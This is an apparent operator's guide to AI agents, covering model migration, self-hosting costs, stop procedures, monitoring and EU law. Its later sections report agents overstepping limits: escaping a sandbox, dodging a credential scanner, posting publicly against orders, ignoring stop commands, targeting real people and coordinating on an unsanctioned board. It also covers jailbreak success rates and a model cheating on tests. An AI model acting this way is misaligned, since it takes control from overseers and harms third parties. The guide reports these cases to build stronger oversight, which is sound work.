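| 22 to 35 | Run both models on live jobs |
| 36 to 45 | Move jobs over in stages |
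| 46 to 60 | Run everything on the new model, with the old one ready |

Switching back to the old model doesn't undo what the new model has done. Refunds it issued stay paid, and its notes in the shared memory remain there for the old model to read. The operator should save a copy of the shared memory before the new model's first live job and mark which model wrote each later entry.

### A replacement that passes 90 tasks instead of 92

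Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. The old model passes 92 of the 100 test tasks and the new one passes 90, but the new one fails 6 that the old one passed. It must then have passed 4 that the old one failed:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| **Old model fails** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

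Only the 10 tasks with different results help to show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of any split other than five to five is

$$1 - \binom{10}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = 1 - \frac{252}{1024} \approx 0.75$$

A six-to-four split is therefore no evidence that the new model is worse, but it is also poor evidence that the two are equal, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to 4 points better. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus 2 points would take roughly 1,000 tasks.

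The total also says nothing about which tasks failed. The operator can run each of the six ten more times with both models. The results might be:

| Task | Old model | New model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three refunds from German orders | 10 of 10 each | 0 of 10 each | The new model writes dates in a format that the shop's software rejects |
| Refund for a partly used gift card | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Both models are unreliable |
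| Refund split between two cards | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Both models are unreliable |
| Refund of $900, which needs approval | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | The new model sometimes pays without asking |

The date problem accounts for half of the losses, and one line in the instructions will probably fix it. The gift card and the split refund were among the six by chance, and the old model had already been getting them wrong in live work.

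The difference between three failures in ten runs and none could be chance, but the $900 refund is enough to decide the matter because it shows that the new model can pay out money without permission. The old model's ten clean runs aren't very reassuring either, since a model that skipped approval 20 percent of the time would still produce ten clean runs about one time in nine. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

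The operator should therefore have the payment service refuse any refund above $500 that a person hasn't approved, whichever model is running. Once that limit and the fix for the dates are in place, both models should run all 100 tasks again, because a new instruction can break something that used to work. They should also run some tasks that nobody looked at while changing the instructions, to check that the changes work outside the test set too. If the new model still does about as well as the old one, it can start on 5 percent of the refunds below $500.

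### Exit plans under the EU's financial resilience law

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the European Union to plan for the loss of a provider. Under Article 28, they must have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a "critical or important function". This rule would probably cover an agent that screens payments for fraud but not one that drafts marketing emails.

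The exit strategy must cover the provider's failure, a decline in service quality and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching other rules or harming its service to customers. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house. DORA requires firms to document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

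The inventory, export and test results from the migration procedure can provide much of that documentation. For a realistic test, a firm can block the usual model in a copy of the system and have staff move the agent to its replacement, using only what the firm has stored itself. A bank can then record how long the move took, how many fraud cases the replacement missed and which records it couldn't open.

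Article 30 of DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include an adequate transition period during which the provider continues the service. It also requires contracts to let the firm recover its data in an easily accessible format when they end. An encrypted block that only OpenAI can read isn't easily accessible, but DORA doesn't settle whether a model's private reasoning counts as the customer's data. A bank that wants it to count should have that written into the contract.

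A transition period would have helped Windsurf, which had less than five days between the notice and the cut-off. It would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had to obey the government's order regardless of its contracts. To prepare for an order like that, a bank needs a second model that it has already tested and approved for the same work.

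## Deciding whether to host the model yourself

An operator who doesn't want a provider to be able to change or withdraw the model can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model can run on machines rented from a cloud company or on the operator's own.

### Who controls each arrangement

| | Provider's closed model | Open-weight model on rented machines | Open-weight model on owned machines |
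|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The provider | The operator | The operator |
| Who can cut access | The provider, or a government through the provider | The cloud company, though the operator can move the weights to another one | Nobody from a distance, but a power cut or a broken chip has the same effect |
| Who can read the data | The provider, within the limits of the contract | The operator, and possibly the cloud company, which controls the hardware | The operator |
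| Who can stop the agent | The operator and the provider | The operator and the cloud company | The operator |

In all three arrangements, outside tools receive whatever the agent sends them, and their owners can refuse its requests.

Local hosting also removes the problem of encrypted reasoning. The model produces its reasoning on the operator's machine, so the harness can store it as readable text.

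Operators can get part of this control without running their own machines. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks sell access to open-weight models, and if one of them cuts an operator off, another may offer the same model. But *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some hosts run a model in a way that makes it perform worse.

### What the operator still depends on

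Large models need a lot of hardware. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's open-weight model Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 14 H100 chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take 550 GB and fit on an eight-chip machine with 640 GB of memory. That leaves at most 90 GB for the key-value caches of all sessions together, so the context window still fills up and the harness still has to shorten the context.

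Rented machines depend on the cloud company's capacity and the operator's account there, while owned machines depend on local power and spare parts. An agent that sends email or takes payments still needs outside services for those tasks.

Models also differ in their licences. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists Google's Gemma 4 31B as open for restricted use only, so an operator has to read its terms before hosting it.

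An operator who hosts the model is responsible for security updates and may have little time to install them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. They tested only Firefox, but fixes for much of the software that runs open-weight models are also public. The operator should install updates promptly and keep the machine off the public internet.

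### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Epoch's October 2025 study had found a lag of three months.

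This method favors open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required an outright higher score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch thinks even its own estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed companies don't release all of their best models. The LessWrong post estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show.

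In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI warns against applying these results to other abilities.

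The next table adds later measurements from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Raschka, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | Best tested | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
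| 3 December 2026 | General index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Ergo is the leading American open-weight model, so a company that rules out Chinese models will be about three months further behind.

### Why the average lag doesn't settle the choice

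The same model can lead on one kind of work and trail far behind on another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

The average also depends on which tests go into it. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that most of it came from private tests or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counted Kimi as open-weight, although its weights weren't out yet. The best models anyone could download were 26 points behind.

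A lag of a few months can also leave a large gap in ability if closed models have just improved sharply, as they did on cybersecurity in April 2026. CAISI, the US counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

For many jobs, however, last spring's closed models were already good enough, so an open-weight model that matches them is good enough too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

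General indexes also don't measure how well a model follows standing instructions after compaction, which varied widely among open-weight models in Chen's tests. Running the migration tests described earlier on the agent's own jobs is a much better guide.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a suitable machine rents for $20 an hour. It costs $14,400 over 30 days, whether or not the agent uses it. If a provider charges $1 per million tokens, the machine breaks even at

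$$\frac{\$14{,}400}{\$1 \text{ per million}} = 14.4 \text{ billion tokens}$$

That is about 5,600 tokens a second without a pause. Agents often pay less than $1 per million because most of their input comes from the cache. AISI gives the cost of runs of 100 million tokens, which works out to these prices:

| Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even volume in 30 days | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
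| $0.85 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16.9 billion | 6,500 |
| $0.46 (GLM-5.2) | 31 billion | 12,100 |
| $0.012 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 1.2 trillion | 467,000 |

The $20 hourly rent is still an assumption, because rents vary with the chip, region and contract length. At $10 an hour, all the volumes halve.

Jobs are a more useful measure than tokens here, because the machine can also reuse cached text, so token counts overstate its work. The 200-call job with compaction from the earlier cost example uses about 640,000 new input tokens, 15 million cached tokens and 140,000 output tokens, including the summaries. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40, $0.26 and $4.40 per million tokens respectively, so the job costs $5.40. The machine breaks even at about 2,700 jobs a month, or one every 16 minutes. At that pace, it has to process about 660 new input tokens and generate about 140 output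 tokens every second. A load test with real sessions will show whether it can sustain that rate.

The operator also needs a spare machine in case the first one fails, and someone to run the system. If the spare costs as much as the first machine and half an engineer's time costs $7,500 a month, the total is $36,300 a month.

| Hosted alternative | Cost of one job | Jobs to cover one machine | Jobs to cover two machines and staff |
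|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.00 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $5.40 | 2,700 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, compacted below 100,000 tokens | $0.26 | 55,000 | 140,000 |

The Haiku figure assumes the same surcharge for writing to the cache as on Opus. In October, Haiku 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than any downloadable open-weight model, though Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken it. Saving money is a poor reason to rent a machine if Haiku can do the job.

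Self-hosting compares worse when the machines sit idle. If all the work arrives during 176 office hours a month, they are idle three-quarters of the time. To match GLM-5.2's hosted price, they would have to finish 38 jobs an hour during office hours, compared with 9 if the work arrived evenly around the clock.

Buying a machine can be cheaper than renting one, but only if the operator uses it for long enough. For example, a $300,000 machine that lasts three years costs about $8,300 a month, plus $1,100 for power if it draws 10 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of $9,400 is well below the $14,400 rent, though it excludes space and repairs. If the operator needs the machine for only one year and can't resell it, the total rises to about $26,100 a month.

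Hosted prices may also fall after the operator has committed to a machine. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that the Chinese company MiniMax claims to have cut costs by 70 percent. If GLM-5.2's price fell that much, the break-even point with two machines and staff would rise from 6,700 jobs to about 22,000. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that competition between hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. A host can also share each machine among many customers, so a single operator will find it hard to run the model for less. Most operators who host a model themselves will therefore be paying for control or confidentiality.

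### A local model for essential duties

An operator can use a closed model for everyday work and keep a local one for the few tasks that can't be interrupted. For an online shop, these might be spotting urgent messages, holding orders that can't ship and preparing refunds for a person to approve. A weaker local model may handle these tasks well because they are narrower than the agent's full job.

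It may also fit on much cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A single rented chip at $2.50 an hour, an eighth of the price of the machine above, costs $1,800 a month. The model should run in a different cloud from the system it is meant to replace.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used one such model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Few companies know these models as well as Hugging Face does, so others would need more preparation to do the same.

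The main objection is that a fallback that nobody uses gradually stops working. For example, a password expires, the shop renames a field in its order system, or the engineer who set up the model leaves. If such a change has a 5 percent chance of breaking the fallback each month and nobody checks, the chance that it still works after a year is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$$

The best remedy is to give the local model some real work every day. If it sorts 5 of every 100 incoming messages, staff will notice an expired password within hours. But sorting messages doesn't test whether the model can prepare refunds, so the operator should also block the closed model for an hour each month and have the local model handle all the essential work.

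These drills take staff time. An operator who can't spare it is better off with a tested model from a second provider, or with a script that pauses the work safely.

### Safeguards the operator has to replace

Providers can monitor how people use a model, block dangerous requests and ban users. As AISI explains, once a model's weights are public, its developer can't apply these measures everywhere the model is used. The model may still refuse some harmful requests because of its training, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

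An open-weight model's refusals may be weak from the start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other models. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models, and in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

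For an ordinary business agent, hidden instructions in an email or web page are a more likely problem. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to release more open-weight models, cites independent tests that found Chinese models far easier to hijack than American ones. A model can also break rules without an attacker. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating its instructions.

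With no provider watching, the operator has to take on several jobs:

- deciding who may use the model and checking what they send it
- testing each new version for hijacking and rule-breaking before giving it real credentials
- limiting what the agent's credentials allow, as in the inbox example
- recording every call and tool action where the agent can't alter the record
- responding to alerts, including at night

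Responding to alerts may cost more than the machines. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. The cost example includes only half of one full-time job. A small operator can pay a security company to watch the alerts, or let the agent send messages, make payments and delete data only while staff are at work.

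## Who can stop a hosted agent and see what it has done

The provider, the operator, the user and the tool owners can each stop only part of a hosted agent's work. An operator who hosts the model themselves can at least halt the agent by switching off a machine.

### Who holds which switch

Suppose a company uses an agent to sort 400 job applications. A recruiter gives it tasks in a chat window. The harness and the sandbox run on rented cloud servers, the model belongs to a provider, and the agent sends messages through an outside email service.

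| Power | Provider | Operator (the company) | User (the recruiter) | Tool owner (the email service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt model calls | Can block the account or withdraw the model | Can revoke its key to the model | Only through a button the operator has built | No |
| End the process | Only if it also hosts the harness or sandbox | Yes, through its cloud account | Only if the agent runs on the recruiter's own computer | No |
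| Revoke credentials | Only the key to the model | Every key it has issued | Access to the recruiter's own accounts, such as a calendar | Can refuse any key to its service |
| Read the record | Model calls, for as long as it keeps them | Logs from the harness, the cloud and most tools | The chat, and whatever the operator chooses to show | Every request to its service |
| Undo actions | No | Where the tool allows it | In the recruiter's own files and calendar | Sometimes, for example by holding unsent messages |

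The recruiter will often notice a problem first but has the least power. The company has the most, but that power may be split among an engineer with the cloud password, an administrator who manages email and a manager who holds the contract with the provider. If the provider blocks the company's account, it stops every agent the company runs, including the ones that work properly.

### One stop request

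At 14:00 the agent misreads an instruction to rank the applicants and starts rejecting them. In the sandbox, it runs a script that emails rejections to 150 people, one every ten seconds. It also puts the other 250 rejections in a job queue, which will send them at 15:00. If the harness stops, a scheduler restarts it within a minute, and the handoff for the next session ends with "finish the rejections".

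At 14:05, after 30 emails, the recruiter types "stop" and closes the chat. Closing the chat leaves the servers running. The harness is waiting for the script to finish, and it adds new messages to the model's context only at the next call. Unless the harness can interrupt a running tool, the model won't receive the message until 14:25, after the script has sent all 150 emails.

| Action at 14:05 | Script in the sandbox | Batch queued for 15:00 | Scheduled restart |
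|---|---|---|---|
| Type "stop" | Runs until 14:25 | Goes out unless the model then cancels it | Stays on |
| Close the chat | Keeps running | Goes out | Stays on |
| Clear the context | Keeps running | Goes out | Stays on, and a new session reads the handoff |
| Block the model calls | Keeps running, since it needs no model | Goes out for the same reason | Starts a harness that waits for access |
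| End the harness | Keeps running on its own server | Goes out | Starts the harness again within a minute |
| Revoke the email credential | Can't send | Can't send | New session can't send |

Clearing the context makes the problem worse here, because it deletes the recruiter's order to stop but leaves the instruction to finish the rejections. Only revoking the credential stops the emails, and some may still go out afterward. Some services issue temporary access tokens that keep working for up to an hour after someone revokes the main key. The email service may also have accepted messages that it hasn't delivered yet, and only the service can hold those back.

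A complete stop therefore takes several steps:

1. Revoke the email credential, ask the service to hold undelivered messages, and try a test email to check that it fails.
2. Turn off the scheduler.
3. Pause the queue but keep its contents, which show what the agent was about to send.
4. Freeze the sandbox, copy its disk and end its processes.
5. End the harness and revoke its key to the model.
6. Mark the handoff as cancelled, so that no later session resumes the job.

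If someone stops the harness before turning off the scheduler, the scheduler will restart the agent within a minute. Deleting the sandbox instead of freezing it would destroy the script, which is the best evidence of what went wrong. The operator can set up one button that runs all six steps and let the recruiter use it. An agent that makes changes in stages also needs a recovery script like the one described earlier for a shop's website, with its own credential that the button doesn't revoke.

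None of these steps requires the model to obey. Yue's agent kept deleting email after she ordered it to stop, until she killed its processes. When AISI studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people during a cybersecurity test, researchers repeatedly edited the summary of the model's work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That was an unusual setting, and an ordinary business agent may well respond to a correction, but an operator can't count on it in an emergency.

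### A stop drill

The time limit for a stop should depend on how fast the agent can do damage. If it takes $r$ unwanted actions a minute, the total is

$$r \times (\text{minutes to notice} + \text{minutes to stop})$$

The hiring agent sends six emails a minute. If the company is willing to apologise to 20 applicants wrongly rejected after the order to stop, the agent has to stop within $20/6$, or about 3.3 minutes, so three minutes is a sensible limit. The agent also ran for five minutes before the recruiter noticed, which brings the total to 48 wrong rejections. A cap of one email a minute at the email service would reduce that to eight, while a button that stopped the agent instantly would still leave 30.

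The operator runs the drill on a copy of the system that sends only to test addresses. The copy has a running script, a queued batch and a scheduled restart, like those in the example. Someone who didn't build the agent then gets the message "stop it" without warning. Timing starts with that message, so the result includes the time taken to find the button or a person with the right password. At least one drill should take place outside office hours.

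| Part | Evidence that it has stopped |
|---|---|
| Emails | The email service's log shows none after three minutes, and a test with the old credential fails |
| Script | The cloud's list of processes no longer includes it |
| Queue | 15:00 passes and all 250 test messages remain unsent |
| Restart | The scheduled time passes without a new session |
| Model calls | The provider's usage page shows none after three minutes |

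The drill passes only if every row passes. A message from the agent saying it has stopped is not evidence that all activity has stopped, because the script and the queue can continue without the model.

If an agent acts rarely, its silence is weak evidence that it has stopped. A running agent that sends an average of two emails a day, at random times, has a 92 percent chance of sending none in any given hour. The operator would have to wait a day and a half for the chance of silence to fall to 5 percent, so it is much quicker to test whether the revoked credential still works.

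The operator should repeat the drill whenever the hosting, the scheduler or the credentials change, because an existing stop button can easily fail to stop a background job added later.

### Finding out what the agent did, and undoing it

Once the agent has stopped, the company has to find out who received a rejection. The session log shows that the model started the script, but it doesn't list the recipients because the script sent the emails without going back to the model. The provider's records have the same gap. The email service's log lists every recipient, so the company should start there and then use the session log to work out why the emails were sent.

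Records kept outside the agent can also reveal problems nobody suspected. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The transfers led AISI to the unsanctioned actions it later studied in Mythos 5. It found such actions in 10 of 122 test runs and no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this isn't a failure rate for commercial agents. In December, Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect such behaviour is falling behind what models can do.

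In October three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits of its task without an operator or attacker telling it to. Eurasia Review's article suggests recording, for each incident, the assignment, the limit the agent crossed, the evidence, the effects and how people contained it. The practices mainly concern training and testing advanced agents, but the same record would suit the hiring agent too.

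Undoing the damage is harder than recording it. The company can cancel an interview booking, but it can't make 48 people forget a rejection. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state. Restoring the agent's memory from yesterday's copy may also bring back a permission that someone revoked this morning, so the company has to reapply the latest revocations before it restarts the agent.

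### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Provider monitoring could in principle catch what a recruiter misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused one of its own models, which was in limited internal use. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

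In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it got around a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time isn't enough, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even if each one looks acceptable.

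OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. It also built a monitor that reads the whole session as it runs. If the monitor detects a possible breach, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

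OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out before running. Such a command could be serious for an operator whose log and monitor run under the same account as the agent, because it could kill them too, so the log and monitor should run under a separate account.

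The account shows that a provider can notice bad behaviour in a long session, stop the model and restore access later, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI gives no detection rate or number of false alarms, judged the severity itself, and acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes shared messages on an unsanctioned board between 7 and 13 July, during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's account doesn't mention that incident, so it is unclear whether the new monitor covered those agents. A monitor that reads each session separately could also miss a plan spread over many sessions.

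OpenAI was the provider, the operator and the user, so it could read every record and stop every part of the system. By contrast, the hiring company's provider sees the model calls but not the queue or the scheduler.

Even OpenAI couldn't fully undo the effects of the GitHub submission. It closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

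### Do resets and hosting make an agent easier to control?

The argument that session resets and hosting make agents easier to control starts with the fact that a model doesn't carry a plan from one session to the next by itself. Ding and colleagues explain that if an agent keeps nothing between tasks, a designer only has to check the current prompt and permissions. An unwanted plan then ends with the session. Hosting adds a second safeguard because the provider can withdraw a model from all its customers within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

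That second safeguard works only while the model depends on a host. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success in tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself elsewhere rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. It reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying and considered success in real conditions unlikely at the time, as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* noted.

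The opposing case is that most useful agents keep some things after a reset. Credentials, lists of unfinished tasks, scheduled triggers and promises to outsiders survive, while the user's rules and the reasons for past actions may not. If the recruiter asks a new session why the agent rejected an applicant, the model can only construct a plausible answer from whatever records remain. The provider also controls its own off switch, so the company can't make the provider use it when the company needs it to, or stop the provider from using it for its own reasons.

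Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different agents. The first argument holds for an agent that stores nothing, such as one that translates a document and returns it. For the hiring agent, a reset helps only if the company also clears the handoff, the queue and the scheduler. Clearing only the context removes the restraints but leaves the plan in place.

An operator can test whether a cancelled task stays cancelled by giving the agent a harmless recurring task in a copy of the system, cancelling it, resetting the context and starting 20 new sessions. If any session resumes the task, some stored record still contains it. If none does, that is encouraging, but the task could still resume in up to about 14 percent of sessions.

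The argument for hosting is stronger for rare and extreme cases than for everyday mistakes. A provider that sees the same dangerous behaviour in many customers' sessions can act on a pattern that no single operator could detect, but it is unlikely to notice when one company's agent rejects what it was meant to rank. Operators should therefore treat the provider's off switch as a backup and build a way to stop the agent that works without it.

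### Oversight and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of these measures for systems it classes as high-risk. That class includes systems that select job applicants, so it would cover the hiring agent, but it normally would not cover an agent that fixes code or tidies an inbox.

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. AI companies' customers use the word differently. A "deployer" is whoever uses a system under its own authority for something other than a personal activity. A company that builds its own hiring agent on a hosted model can therefore be both, even though another company supplies the model.

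The design rules are in *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), on logging, and *Article 14* (European Commission), on human oversight. The deployer's duties are in *Article 26* (European Commission).

| Duty | Article | What it means for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically throughout the system's life | 12 | The log must help to identify risks and let the company monitor the agent |
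| Let people override or reverse its output and halt it in a safe state | 14 | The recruiter can reject a ranking and has a working stop button |
| Assign oversight to competent people with authority and support | 26 | The recruiter may press the button without asking first |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as defined in Article 79 | 26 | The company stops the agent and informs its provider and the authorities |
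| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 26 | Harness and cloud logs need a retention setting that long |
| Inform the people affected | 26 | Staff and their representatives hear before the agent starts, and applicants learn that it helps to make decisions about them |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly from then on. Even without such a change, the provider and deployer of a system intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, so a company should take legal advice before assuming that an old agent is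 exempt.

A company could meet the logging duty in Article 26 of the EU AI Act and still be unable to explain what its agent did. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, which may exclude conversations stored on the provider's servers. If the agent's reasoning is encrypted, the company can't read it even when it holds a copy. The company should therefore keep its own readable log of the agent's requests and results.

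An organisational chart that names someone responsible doesn't prove oversight either, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP looks for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, the event that triggers an intervention, a route for escalation and a record of what happened. A written report of each stop drill would provide most of this. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for limits that the system can't override, where appropriate. A mail credential that the agent can't restore is one example.

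### The privacy cost

A monitor that follows a whole session has to read what the agent reads. For the hiring agent, that includes CVs, salary demands and perhaps a note about an illness. If the provider runs the monitor, another company's software, and possibly its staff, can read all of this. The provider could check the text as it arrives and delete it immediately, but then it couldn't use the text to investigate a later complaint. Before sending real applications, the company should find out what the provider's monitor reads, how long the provider keeps it and who may look at it.

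Long retention also increases the damage from a leak. If the company receives 1,000 applications a month, a leaked 30-day log exposes about 1,000 people, and a six-month log exposes about 6,000. Article 26 sets a six-month minimum unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require something different. The Act's enforcement body, the AI Office, can also order companies within its remit to retain data for an investigation, so they need a way to pause automatic deletion.

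The company can reduce the exposure without losing the evidence if the harness logs only the new text from each call. In a job of 200 calls like the earlier one, a CV that the agent opened at call 10 would then appear in the log once, whereas a log of every full request would hold 190 copies of it.

The company can also keep the record of the agent's actions separate from the text of the CVs. The recruiter needs to see that the agent rejected applicant 87 at 14:03 and which rule it applied, but not the applicant's home address. An investigator checking whether the agent treated older applicants unfairly does need the CVs, so deleting them early would defeat part of the purpose of logging. The company can store them under a separate key and require two people to approve access.

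Ding and colleagues warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. If an applicant asks the company to delete their personal data, removing the CV from the log may still leave its contents in a compaction summary, a memory file, a searchable store and the provider's own records. The company can find its own copies only if it has recorded which application each one came from.
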